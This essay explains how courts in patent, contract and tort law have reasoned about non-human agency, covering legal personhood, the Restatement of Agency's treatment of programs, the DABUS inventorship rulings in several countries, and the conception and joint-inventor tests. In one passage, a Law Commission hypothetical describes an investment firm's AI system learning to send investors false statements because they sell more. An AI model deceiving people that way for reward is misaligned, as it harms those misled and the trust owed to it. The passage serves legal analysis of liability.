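# How courts have reasoned about non-human agency in patent, contract and tort law

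## What the law means by a person, an agent and an act

The legal question of non-human agency is when something other than a human being can do something with legal consequences, such as make an invention, agree to a contract, or cause a harm that somebody has to pay for. The question arose with companies long before computers, and lawyers have a settled way of dealing with companies, but machines are a newer problem. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler has applied for patents around the world that name an AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. Air Canada resisted a customer's claim over wrong information from its chatbot by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recounts this argument, which the tribunal rejected. Judges in such cases rarely state a theory of agency. They interpret a statute or extend an older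 rule, and leave their assumptions about agency unstated.

Most of the decisions come from three bodies of law. Patent law determines who made an invention, and so who may own the patent, a time-limited right to stop others from using the invention. Contract law determines whether the parties reached an agreement that a court will enforce, and on what terms. Tort law covers civil wrongs outside contract, such as negligence and defamation, and determines who must compensate the person harmed.

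How much a decision matters depends on who made it. A trial court finds the facts and applies the law to them. Other trial judges may find its reasoning persuasive, but they usually do not have to follow it. An appeal court corrects errors of law, and the courts below it must follow its rulings. In US patent cases, nearly all appeals go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, so one ruling there can govern the whole country. Legislatures set up tribunals to hear particular kinds of dispute, often small ones, and their decisions normally bind only the parties. The Air Canada decision came from such a tribunal in British Columbia, so no court has to follow it.

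### Persons

A legal person is anything the law lets hold rights and duties. Every natural person, meaning a human being, is a legal person, and so are companies and public authorities. Lawyers often think of legal personality as a bundle that includes the ability to own property, to make contracts, and to sue and be sued in one's own name. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes it this way and adds that different kinds of legal person can hold different bundles (quoted by the legal news site Artificial Lawyer in *Should AI Be Granted 'Legal Personality'?*, 2025).

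The rights and duties that come with legal personhood can differ from one field of law to the next. Maritime law sometimes makes a ship itself liable, as DeMott points out in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. But a ship does not instruct the lawyer who defends it and cannot appoint anyone to act for it, and it is not a person for the purposes of agency law. It is therefore hard to say whether something is a person without saying for what purpose.

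The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) explains that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system in English law because it has no legal personality of its own. Anyone who wants a remedy has to find a human being or a company that is legally responsible for it. Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another person's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes influential but non-binding statements on English law and new technology, concluded in 2026 that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool. The taskforce reasoned that the tool is not a person and so has no liability of its own for anyone else to share, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary in *AI and liability* (2026). An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

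### Principals and legal agents

The legal meaning of "agent" is much narrower than the ordinary one, which covers anyone or anything that gets something done. The standard American account is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, published in 2006. A Restatement is an orderly summary of rules that courts have laid down case by case. Judges often cite it but don't have to follow it.

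Section 1.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which Kolt quotes in *Governing AI Agents* (2026), defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which the legal agent must put the principal's interests ahead of the agent's own. The relationship arises only when one person, the principal, "manifests assent" to another person's acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and that other person agrees to do so.

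The element of control can easily be missing. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), one of DeMott's examples, a website published an email alleging that a woman owned paintings looted in the Second World War. She sued the site's commercial sponsor, among others. The sponsor had given the site's operator $8,000 and may well have expected some benefit in return, but the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what the operator published. The operator was therefore not the sponsor's legal agent, and the sponsor was not liable for the email.

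A principal can have control without specifying every step, and agency law assumes that the legal agent will fill gaps in the instructions. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose employer says only that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although the Postal Service would have charged $75. The assistant probably has actual authority to do this, because actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done.

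Agency law requires little ability of a legal agent. DeMott notes that a child with minimal physical and mental ability can bind an adult principal to a contract, even if the child could not make the same contract on his or her own account. But the law strictly requires both the principal and the legal agent to be persons.

### The computer scientist's agent

Computer scientists use the word "agent" differently. In the field's best-known textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent is "just something that acts". Their rational agent selects the action with the best expected score on some performance measure, given the sequence of inputs from its surroundings and its built-in knowledge. A chess program fits this definition because it has the position on the board, the rules and a goal. An AI agent in the current sense also fits. It is software that pursues a goal through many steps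 with little human direction, for instance by planning and booking a holiday from one request.

Under this definition, whether a system is an agent depends on what it does. Nobody has to consent, and nobody's legal position has to change. Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, list further differences. A human agent who exceeds the principal's instructions risks losing pay or owing damages, and agency law relies on fear of those consequences to deter agents from doing so, whereas software faces neither risk. The textbook model also leaves out the third party who deals with the agent and needs to know whom it acts for. Many of agency law's rules exist for that third party's benefit.

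They also argue that software cannot enter a consensual relationship with a human being. Doctrinally, this is less decisive than it sounds, because the Restatement accepts a manifestation of assent, an outward sign, and a chatbot can easily produce the words "I agree". The obstacle is that those words do not come from a person, so the argument again depends on the software's legal status.

### What the Restatement provides for computer programs

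Section 1.04 of the Restatement defines a person as an individual, an organisation with legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations, a governmental body, or any other entity with that capacity, as Powell sets out in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. Under comment e to the section, a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" in the common-law sense. Programs are, at present, "instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

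An instrumentality is a thing that a person uses to alter their own legal position. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement as its Reporter, compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. American statutes on online contracting call a program that transacts without human review an "electronic agent", but the name does not make the program a legal agent.

The classification can disadvantage the user. An employer may not be vicariously liable when an employee goes off on private business and injures someone, because the employee was acting outside the scope of the job. Lawyers call this a frolic. The user of a program cannot make the same argument when it malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected. In DeMott's view, agency law treats the malfunction like the failure of any other piece of equipment. Contract or tort law then determines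 whether the user owes anyone damages.

Kolt takes the words "at present" to suggest that advances in technology could lead to a different rule. Powell, who wants autonomous systems to count as persons in agency law, argues that the drafters were thinking of simple programs that follow fixed instructions. This argument has some force, since the only article the Restatement cites for the rule dates from 2000. But DeMott's reason for the rule is that a program is not a person because it cannot hold legal rights or bear obligations, and that reason does not depend on how simple the program is.

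The Restatement also treats animals as instrumentalities, even though its notes quote the philosopher Charles Taylor for the view that a cat stalking a bird has purposes and desires in a strong sense. If having purposes does not make a cat a person, greater autonomy alone is unlikely to make a program one. A legislature could make programs persons by giving them rights and duties, and they would then fall within the last category in section 1.04.

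### How a company acts and knows

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* defines an act as an outward manifestation of the actor's will. A company has neither a body nor a will. Saylor Academy's textbook chapter *Relationships between Principal and Agent* observes that people say General Motors is building cars in China, even though nobody can shake hands with General Motors. The law connects human beings to the company through attribution, a rule by which an act or a state of mind counts as that of a particular person.

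In contract law, whether an agent binds a principal depends on the agent's authority. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), which DeMott describes, a record company hired singers for recitals that compared live voices with its recordings. The company had authorised the man who engaged them to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he hired them on ordinary, unconditional terms. The court held the company to those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect a restriction unheard of in their trade. The man had apparent authority, which is the power to bind a principal when an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorised and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did.

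The belief that someone has authority to act for a company must be reasonable. In a 2006 case, a seller of scrap railcars let a buyer take them away, but the buyer's cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, a company that had given the buyer an email address at its domain. The court refused to attribute the purchase to Recovery Express. It reasoned that if an email address were enough, a night watchman with one could commit a company to the same contracts as its president.

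An employer is also liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their work, and what a legal agent knows can count as the principal's knowledge. Courts even convict companies of crimes, though companies have no minds, a point that Gervais and Nay emphasize in *The Phantom Agent*. Companies are thus non-humans that the law treats as acting, knowing and intending.

The company is an awkward precedent for machines because attribution ordinarily starts from a human being. In English law, a company is generally guilty of a crime only if a court can attribute to it what a relevant natural person did and thought. The Law Commission tests this with an imaginary investment firm whose AI system writes to investors. The system learns to make false statements because they sell more products, and no employee reads them before they are sent. The offence requires the maker of a statement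 to know that it is false or to be reckless about whether it is. Even if the statements are the company's, there may be nobody in the company whose knowledge would make it guilty. Recklessness would require awareness of the risk and an unreasonable decision to take it.

Powell describes a proposal by the law professor Shawn Bayern to use American state statutes on limited liability companies to put an autonomous system in control of a company with no members. Gervais and Nay argue that several states' laws already allow an AI system to run such a company without continuous human oversight. Only the company would be a legal person, and the ordinary rules of attribution would have no human state of mind to attribute to it. Powell accepts that legislatures could prevent this by amending the statutes.

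### Subjective and objective intent

Subjective intent is what a person actually had in mind, while objective intent is what a reasonable person would infer from their words and conduct. Contract law mostly uses objective intent. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia farmer signed a paper agreeing to sell his farm and later insisted that it had been a joke. The court enforced the sale because his conduct had given the buyer good reason to think he was serious.

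In a perjury case, the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or did not believe it to be true, so a defendant who made an honest mistake is not guilty. Some civil claims also require actual knowledge, but negligence generally does not, because courts compare what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done.

Gervais and Nay want to narrow the gap between the two kinds of intent. They argue that legal intent has never described anyone's inner life, and that courts infer, construct or impute it to allocate responsibility. This is largely right for contract, but for crime it confuses how intent is proved with what intent is. One of their authorities is *Morissette v. United States* (1952), about a man who took spent bomb casings from a government range. Jurors would have had to infer his intent from circumstances, but his guilt depended on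 what he actually believed. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury decide whether he honestly believed the casings were abandoned.

A party can satisfy an objective test even if nobody had the relevant thought at the relevant moment, so a contract can be valid even when a machine made it with no human involved at the time. A subjective test requires that someone had the thought. One such test in US patent law is conception, the formation in an inventor's mind of a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention.

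### Three questions for every decision

The same three questions apply to any ruling about a machine. The first is whether the machine can hold the legal role in dispute (inventor, contracting party, legal agent or wrongdoer). The second is whether its output is the act of the user, the developer, someone else or nobody. The third, where the rule depends on a state of mind, is whose mind counts and whether that person must have had the thought or only appeared to have it. Courts do not always separate these questions, but a ruling that a program is not a person does not settle whose act its output was or what anyone had to know.

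## Whether a machine can be an inventor

Patent judges have had to decide more directly than judges in any other field whether a machine can hold a legal role, nearly always because of patent applications filed by Stephen Thaler. These applications are test cases. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) that Thaler and his collaborators want to establish that AI systems can make inventions and that the owner of such a system can patent them. A court could accept either proposition without the other. One English judge agreed with his colleagues that a machine cannot be an inventor but would still have let the applications proceed.

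### The DABUS applications

Thaler sought patents on a food or drink container that uses fractal shapes and a light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency, called a "Neural Flame" in the American application. He filed in the UK in late 2018 and in the US in July 2019. The UK courts assumed that both inventions were new and not obvious, so these two main conditions for a patent were not in dispute.

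DABUS stands for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience", although the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's judgment in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) has "science" as the last word. According to that judgment, Thaler told the US authorities that he had contributed nothing to the conception of either invention, and that any skilled person could have put the system's output into practice. In place of an inventor's surname, he wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. US law requires a sworn statement from the inventor, and Thaler supplied one on DABUS's behalf. He also filed a document that purported to assign all of DABUS's rights as an inventor to himself.

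Justice Beach gave the fullest judicial description of DABUS in the Federal Court of Australia's *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), relying heavily on Thaler's account. DABUS consists of many artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units whose connections change in training. Each network represents a concept in words or images. Training began with human help, and the examples for the concept of money were "money", "currency", "bill" and "capital". The networks linked themselves into pairs and then into longer chains, and the system presented some of the resulting ideas for a human to approve or reject.

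After that, DABUS ran freely. Random disturbances to the connections produced new chains of concepts. Some networks, called "hot buttons", represented important outcomes such as pleasure. If a chain was unlike anything the system had previously processed and included a hot button, the disturbances stopped and the chain persisted as a memory.

Xie (2023), in *AI Inventorship*, an interview with Thaler, describes DABUS as a machine that did not operate from any human input. That is hard to reconcile with its training, in which somebody chose the concepts and somebody judged the early output. Even Justice Beach, the judge most sympathetic to Thaler, would call the system only semi-autonomous. Whether any of the human work amounted to inventing is a separate question, which the American, British and Australian courts never examined.

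### *Thaler v. Vidal*

The US Patent and Trademark Office treated the applications as incomplete and asked Thaler to name a valid inventor. He refused, and a federal district court in Virginia upheld the Office's position. On appeal, the Federal Circuit said at the start of its opinion that it had only to interpret a definition and did not need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention.

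Since 2011 the Patent Act has defined an inventor as the individual, or the individuals together, who invented or discovered the subject matter of the invention. The Act does not define "individual", so the court turned to *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), in which the Supreme Court interpreted the same word in a different statute and held that it ordinarily means a human being. The Dictionary Act, a general law on how to read federal legislation, supports this reading. Its definition of "person" covers corporations, partnerships and similar bodies "as well as individuals", which implies that individuals differ from artificial entities.

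*Mohamad* also supplied a default rule that "individual" in a statute refers to human beings unless there is some indication that Congress meant otherwise. The case against Thaler rests mainly on this rule. Because the Patent Act does not say whether a machine can be an inventor, he had to find something in it that pointed towards non-human inventors.

The court found that the rest of the Act supported limiting inventors to humans. Congress referred to an inventor as "himself" or "herself", but not "itself". An inventor must also submit an oath or declaration that he or she believes himself or herself to be the original inventor. The court expressly did not decide whether an AI system can form beliefs, and observed only that nothing in the record showed that one could and that Thaler had signed the statements himself.

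The oath argument would be fairly weak on its own. The Act excuses inventors who have died, lack capacity or are unavailable, so being unable to swear an oath does not rule out being an inventor. But those exceptions are for people who could have sworn one in other circumstances, and the court used the oath provision only to confirm an interpretation it had already reached.

Thaler also relied on section 101 of the Act, which allows "whoever" invents something to obtain a patent. "Whoever" can include companies, but the court answered that the same section makes a patent subject to the Act's other conditions, including the definition of an inventor. Thaler also cited section 103, under which the way an invention was made does not defeat patentability. The court read that provision as a rule about obviousness that does not address who can be an inventor. Finally, Thaler argued that patents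 on AI output would encourage innovation. The court rejected this argument because it considered the argument speculative and the Act's text clear.

Two earlier Federal Circuit decisions had said that inventors must be natural persons, and concluded that neither a corporation nor a sovereign state can be an inventor. Under these precedents, giving programs rights and duties would make them persons in agency law but not inventors in US patent law. A company has full legal personality and can own or infringe a patent, but it cannot be an inventor. For a machine to qualify, Congress would have to change the definition of inventor.

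The court also said it was not deciding whether people can patent inventions they make with the help of AI. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 24 April 2023, as Managing IP reported in *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*. The Patent Office has since issued guidance that treats AI as a tool of the human inventor. US judges had not taken a position on that approach by November 2026, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

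### The UK Supreme Court and the cow's calf

The UK's Patents Act 1977 defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, without using the word "individual". This gave Thaler more room to argue that a machine could be an inventor, but all five judges of the UK Supreme Court ruled against him in December 2023, in a judgment by Lord Kitchin.

Lord Kitchin reasoned mainly from the rules on who may receive a patent. Under section 7 of the Act, a patent may be granted to the inventor, to anyone who was already entitled to the invention when the inventor made it (such as an employer), or to a successor to either of those, "and to no other person". An applicant who is not the inventor must therefore trace a right back to the inventor. Section 13 fits this scheme, since it gives the inventor a right to be named and requires the applicant to identify the "person or persons" believed to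 be the inventor.

Lord Kitchin came close to assuming his conclusion when he gave the ordinary meaning of "deviser" as a person who devises a new product or process, since the dispute was about whether a deviser has to be a person. The argument from entitlement is stronger, but alone it shows only that an inventor must be able to hold rights and pass them on, which a company can also do. Lord Kitchin based the further requirement that the inventor be a natural person on the House of Lords decision in *Yeda* (2007), which described the inventor as the natural person who came up with the inventive concept. That case was about rival claims to an invention and did not involve a machine.

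Thaler's second argument depended less obviously on DABUS being a person. Under the doctrine of accession, the owner of a thing owns the new things it produces, so a farmer who owns a cow also owns her calf. Thaler argued that he likewise owned what DABUS produced. He had built it to make inventions, and he was the first to possess them. On this view, a rule of law gave him the invention as soon as it existed, just as an employer is entitled to an employee's invention.

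The Supreme Court rejected Thaler's argument that the doctrine of accession entitled him to what DABUS produced, for two reasons. The Act refers to entitlement to "the invention", which the court read as an invention devised by a person. If DABUS was not an inventor, Thaler had nobody through whom to claim. The court also held that accession concerns tangible property that produces more tangible property. DABUS had produced concepts for devices and descriptions of how to put them into practice, and the court saw "no principled basis" for extending the doctrine to them.

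The court said little about why tangibility should matter, but there is a good reason. Only one farmer at a time can keep a calf, so the law has to decide which, whereas any number of people can use an idea at once. The state stops them only by granting a patent, on conditions set out in the Act. Owning a machine might well entitle Thaler to the papers it prints, or let him keep its results secret, but it does not follow that he is entitled to a patent.

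The employment analogy fails for a related reason. When an employee makes an invention at work, the employer may own the patent, but the employee remains the inventor. So even a rule that gave Thaler ownership of his machine's output would have left his application without an inventor.

Lord Justice Birss, who dissented in the Court of Appeal, would have accepted that result. He agreed that DABUS could not be an inventor, but he thought Thaler had done what section 13 required by honestly stating who he believed the inventor was and how he claimed to have obtained the right to a patent. In Birss's view, the Patent Office's job did not include checking whether that claim was legally sound. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys supported Birss's reasoning before the Supreme Court.

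Lord Kitchin accepted that the Office does not investigate plausible statements of fact, and that the requirement deliberately protects applicants who make genuine mistakes. But Thaler had made no mistake of fact. He said that a machine had produced the inventions and that he owned the machine. Even if true, those facts gave him no right to a patent. This seems the better answer to Birss. The duty to show where the right came from would have little point if the Office had to accept a claim that was legally impossible on the applicant's own account.

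### The Australian disagreement

For about nine months, Australian law allowed a machine to be an inventor. The country's Patents Act does not define "inventor", and in July 2021 Justice Beach set aside the patent office's refusal of Thaler's application.

Beach's argument from language was that "inventor" is an agent noun, like "computer", "dishwasher" or "lawnmower", and such nouns can name either a person or a thing that performs the action. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations and came to mean a machine when machines could do them. Beach thought "inventor" could change in the same way. Older dictionaries defined an inventor as a person because there were no other inventors to describe.

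Beach also relied on the Act's stated object of promoting economic wellbeing through technological innovation and the spread of technology. If only human beings can be inventors, he reasoned, an invention that no human devised cannot be patented, so its owner has a reason to keep it secret. Somebody who merely noticed the machine's output might also claim to have invented it. Beach borrowed an example from the law professor Ryan Abbott, who also represented Thaler in the American and British cases. A person asks an AI system for a phone battery that lasts twice as long, and the system returns a finished design. If recognising the result is enough to make someone an inventor, an intern or house guest who happens to read the output first could qualify.

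Beach found no requirement in the Act that an inventor have a particular mental state. To decide whether something involves an inventive step, an Australian court asks whether it would have been obvious to a hypothetical skilled person. This test is objective, so the actual inventor's thinking is irrelevant. Beach is right about the test, but it determines whether an idea deserves a patent. Thaler's difficulty lay in the separate rules courts use to decide who made the idea and who is entitled to the patent.

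Beach dealt with entitlement by separating the inventor from the owner. DABUS could be the inventor, but it could not apply for a patent or own one. Thaler could still "derive title" from it, because he owned and controlled the machine and had taken possession of its output. Beach compared this to owning the offspring of animals or the crops on one's land, an argument the UK Supreme Court later rejected. He added that if a thief took the invention and applied for a patent, Thaler could demand that the thief hand it over, without title having to pass through DABUS.

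In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (April 2022), a Full Court of five judges from Beach's own court, the Federal Court of Australia, unanimously reversed his decision on appeal. They started from section 15 of the Act, which lists who may receive a patent. The first is "a person who is the inventor", and the others are people who obtain their right from the inventor in some way. The Full Court read "inventor" in the same sense throughout the list, whereas Beach's reading required the word to mean a person in the first category and anything at all in a later one. The judges also pointed out that something without a legal identity cannot assign a right.

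The Full Court supported this reading with history. The English Statute of Monopolies of 1624, which Australian patent law still uses to define an invention, allowed a patent to be granted to the "true and first inventor". Later judges described the patent as a reward for that person's ingenuity. The Full Court concluded from these cases that the law of entitlement assumes that an invention arises from the mind of a natural person. It conceded that none of the cases had involved a machine, and that their references to a "person" did not definitively settle the point.

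The history of English law complicates that conclusion, because for a long time the law also counted as an inventor someone who had only brought an invention in from abroad. The Full Court acknowledged this and explained that foreign travel was dangerous and that importing a new technique was a valuable service. Under that rule, which has since disappeared, the legal inventor could be someone whose own mind had not produced the idea. The older law therefore gives more support to the view that patents reward people for useful contributions than to a fixed rule about whose mind produced the invention.

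The Commissioner of Patents argued that patents exist to encourage human effort, and that nobody can encourage a machine. This argument is weaker than it appears, because Thaler would have received the patent, and a patent could encourage him and others to build and run such systems. Companies already invest in research expecting to own what their employees invent. The court had no evidence on whether a similar incentive for owners of AI systems would do more good than harm, which is an economic question.

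The Full Court criticised Beach mainly for approaching the Act through the policy he thought desirable, and the criticism is fair. His agent-noun argument shows that English speakers could call a machine an inventor, but it is not much evidence that Parliament used the word that way. Beach also reasoned that the Act allowed machine inventors because nothing in it expressly excluded them. The Federal Circuit was interpreting a word with a settled default meaning, and it took the statute's silence about machines to exclude them. The two judgments differ partly because the statutes differ, and partly because the two courts placed the burden of showing what the legislature meant on different sides.

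The Full Court was also unconvinced by the fear behind much of Beach's reasoning that nobody could patent the result unless DABUS was the inventor. The parties had agreed that Thaler was not the inventor, but the Full Court replied that their agreement could not decide the matter, because whether someone is an inventor is a question of law. It left open whether the application had a human inventor. Australia's top court then ended the application, according to Managing IP's *Australia's top court kills DABUS and landmark AI inventor ruling*.

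### Other patent offices and courts

The European Patent Office refused Thaler's application in January 2020, and its Legal Board of Appeal dismissed his appeal in December 2021. The Office also turned down his request to refer questions to the higher Enlarged Board of Appeal. Courts in New Zealand rejected the DABUS application too, as Law360 Canada notes in *Canadian Intellectual Property Office rules AI cannot be inventor*.

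In Japan, according to a summary that the Japanese authorities gave to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, Thaler argued that the statutory definition of "invention" covers inventions made by AI, and that an application like his did not have to name an inventor. The Tokyo District Court dismissed the claim in May 2024, and the Intellectual Property High Court of Japan (2025) dismissed his appeal in January 2025. The High Court held that an invention is patentable under the existing Act only if its inventor is a natural person, and it treated the problems of AI inventions as matters for legislative policy.

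The Japanese Supreme Court dismissed the final appeal on 4 March 2026, which made that judgment final. SOFTIC, a Japanese organisation concerned with software and the law, reported the decision and said it hoped the legislature would now settle whether patents can protect inventions made by AI.

Canada's Patent Appeal Board recommended in June 2025 that the Commissioner of Patents refuse the DABUS application, and the Commissioner did so. According to Mondaq's *AI Inventor Coming to Canada*, the Board saw the patent system as a bargain designed to encourage human ingenuity and thought that counting AI systems as inventors would be a "radical departure" from what the legislation meant. Thaler appealed to the Federal Court of Canada on 5 December 2025. *DABUS Down, Not Done* (2025) says the appeal directly attacks the Board's reading of the statute. Commentators expected a ruling in 2026, but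 the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

South Africa is the exception. In 2021 it granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor, the first patent of its kind, as noted in Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022). South African officials check the formalities of an application but not its substance, and Mondaq's *Canadian Patent Appeal Board Says AI Cannot Be an Inventor* suggests that Thaler succeeded only for that reason. The grant shows that his application met the formal requirements, but it gives other courts no reasoning to follow. When Thaler cited it in the US, the Federal Circuit replied that the South African office had not interpreted the US Patent Act.

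Germany's highest civil court allowed Thaler to proceed by naming himself as the inventor, which raises the question of how much a person must contribute to qualify as one. Elsewhere the position has changed little. In *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, Singh, Sareen and Joshi wrote in September 2026 that US, European and Indian law all still required inventors to be natural persons.

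### *Thaler v. Perlmutter* and copyright

Thaler brought a parallel copyright case over an image, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, which he said one of his AI systems had created autonomously. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, identifies the system as DABUS. The US Copyright Office refused to register the image because it had no human author, and the federal appeal court in Washington, DC, upheld the refusal in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, which leaves the appeal court's decision standing without a Supreme Court ruling on the question (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case*, 2026).

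The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the appeal court had no word like "individual" to rely on and looked at the statute as a whole. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years, and some rights pass to the author's surviving spouse and children. These provisions make little sense if the author is a machine. The court's method was closer to the UK Supreme Court's than to the Federal Circuit's, because the UK court also asked whether a machine could fit into a scheme that the legislature had built around people.

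The copyright result does not settle the patent question. Copyright protects a particular expression, even an unremarkable drawing, whereas a patent requires a new and non-obvious technical idea and can be used to stop people who reached the same idea independently. Justice Beach found the comparison with copyright unhelpful for Australian patents, because copyright law requires a human author and also gives authors moral rights, such as the right to be credited. His overall conclusion was later overturned, but his caution about borrowing from another statute is reasonable, since a different result in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* would not have removed the word "individual" from the US Patent Act.

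Thaler also argued on appeal that he was the author because he had made and used the system. The court did not consider this argument because he had waived it in the Copyright Office proceedings. The American copyright case, like the patent cases, therefore leaves open how a court would treat a person who claimed the work as their own from the beginning.

### How far the rulings concern what machines can do

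The courts that ruled against Thaler mostly did not dispute his account that DABUS generated the inventions. In the US, the Patent Office chose not to challenge it for the purposes of the case, and the Federal Circuit had to work from undisputed facts. The UK Supreme Court said that nobody had investigated whether DABUS generated the inventions, and that the UK patent office could not question Thaler's assertions. In Australia, the parties agreed that the alleged invention was DABUS's output.

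The rulings are therefore conditional. If a machine produced a technical advance that no human invented, existing statutes do not allow a patent that names the machine as inventor. Although the judgments describe DABUS as having invented something, the rulings are not evidence that it did or that machines cannot invent.

A few passages are easy to misread in the second way. When Lord Kitchin wrote that DABUS "did not devise any relevant invention", he meant that what DABUS did is not devising within the meaning of the Act. Read alone, the sentence sounds like a finding that the system was not clever enough, but he had assumed throughout that DABUS created the technical advances on its own. He had chosen the words "technical advance" and "create" to avoid prejudging the legal issue. The Full Court's remark about the mind of a natural person is likewise about where a right to a patent comes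 from.

A much more capable system than DABUS might pick its own research problem, design a drug and run the experiments that show it works. The argument from "individual" would still exclude it, and so would the UK argument, because the system would still be unable to hold or transfer rights. The Federal Circuit's comment on beliefs is the only part of its reasoning that evidence about a machine's abilities could affect, and the court did not need that comment to reach its result. Progress in AI could make these rulings look less sensible as policy without making them wrong as interpretations of the statutes. The Full Court said that the policy questions needed attention "with some urgency", including who should own an AI system's inventions and whether the standard for an inventive step should rise.

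The outcome also depended on Thaler's own account. UK law presumes that an applicant is entitled to the patent unless someone shows otherwise, and the patent office does not routinely check who devised an invention. Lord Kitchin remarked that the result might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. Someone with the same machine and the same output could therefore get past the stage at which Thaler failed by naming themselves as the inventor. In the US, they would have to swear that they believed themselves to be the inventor, which is riskier if they do not believe it, and a competitor could later challenge the patent on the ground that they were not.

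## Conception, and which human made an invention that a machine helped produce

An inventor has to be human, so a patent application for something a machine helped produce must name a person who contributed enough to qualify as an inventor. In the US, the main test of whether someone contributed enough is conception. Judges developed it in disputes between people, such as over which of two laboratories made an invention first or whether a colleague should have been named on a patent. The test rests on the assumption that every idea in an invention came from a person.

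### Having the idea and making it work

The leading case is the Federal Circuit's *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1994), about patents on AZT, a drug for HIV. AZT was already a known compound in October 1984, when Janet Rideout of the drug company Burroughs Wellcome picked it and several others for tests on two mouse viruses of the same family as HIV. AZT did well, and by 6 February 1985 the company had drafted a patent application that described how to prepare it as a medicine and what doses to give people with HIV, although nobody had yet tested it against HIV. Government scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested it later that month, knowing it only as Compound S, and found that it worked.

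Two makers of generic drugs argued that the NIH scientists were joint inventors, because Burroughs Wellcome had only a hope until it heard their results. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument for five of the six patents. It described conception as the mental part of inventing, when the inventor forms "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". Conception is complete when a person of ordinary skill could carry out the idea without extensive research or experimentation. The inventor must have a particular solution in mind, not just a general goal or research plan.

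Reduction to practice is the later stage, in which someone builds the invention and finds out that it works. Doing this does not make anyone an inventor if somebody else has already had the complete idea. An inventor can conceive something while doubting that it will work, and the reasons for choosing it do not matter. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had settled on the compound, the preparation and the dosage before the NIH reported its test results. The tests took rare skill, but they only confirmed the scientists' idea.

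The sixth patent covered the use of AZT to raise a patient's count of T-cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The trial judge thought any expert would expect the rise. The Federal Circuit sent this part of the case back because the question was what the named inventors had actually thought, and the evidence on that was mixed. Judge Lourie dissented on this point because he considered the rise an inevitable result of the treatment, so that whoever conceived the treatment was entitled to it. But if conception is a mental event, the majority was right to ask what the inventors had thought, since an effect can be inevitable without anyone having thought of it.

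Courts cannot observe a mental event, so they require corroborating evidence, preferably a document, written at the time, that would let a skilled person make the invention. The draft application was such evidence, but it was not the conception itself, which the court said "occurs in the inventors' minds, not on paper".

To conceive a new chemical substance, an inventor must know its structure and a way of making it, not just what it should do. In two earlier cases, the alleged inventors claimed to have conceived the DNA that codes for a human protein before they knew its sequence, but the courts found no conception until experiments revealed the sequence. An inventor therefore sometimes conceives an invention only by successfully making it.

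A scientist's doubts about an idea may concern only whether it will work, or they may show that the scientist has not yet decided how to carry it out, and it can be hard to tell which. In May 2025 the Federal Circuit sent a long dispute over CRISPR gene editing back to the patent office's appeal board. According to Morrison Foerster's *Federal Circuit Vacates and Remands in Long-Pending Dispute over CRISPR IP*, the board had wrongly required University of California scientists to know that their invention would work before they could have conceived it. Sherkow (2025), in *A “Bare Hope of A Result”*, criticises the ruling as self-contradictory and in tension with the conception doctrine.

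### Joint inventors and the Pannu factors

Several people can conceive an invention together. Jaswant Pannu designed an artificial eye lens with supports that ended in loops so they would not snag delicate tissue. William Link, the president of a lens manufacturer, suggested making it from a single piece of plastic. Pannu patented a one-piece lens as sole inventor and later sued another company, Iolab, for infringement. Iolab argued that the patent was invalid because it did not name Link as an inventor.

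In the Federal Circuit's *Pannu v. Iolab Corp.* (1998), the judges held that a jury could reasonably find Link to be an inventor. They set out what a joint inventor must do, in terms now known as the Pannu factors:

1. play a significant part in conceiving the invention or reducing it to practice;
2. add something that is more than trivial in quality, judged against the invention as a whole;
3. do more than tell the real inventors what is already well known in the field.

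A person who fails any one of these requirements is not a joint inventor. IPWatchdog's *CAFC Reverses Delaware Court on Question of Joint Inventorship* (2023) reports that a man who had suggested preheating meat in an infrared oven failed to get his name added to a Hormel Foods patent on precooking bacon. The Federal Circuit found his contribution "insignificant in quality".

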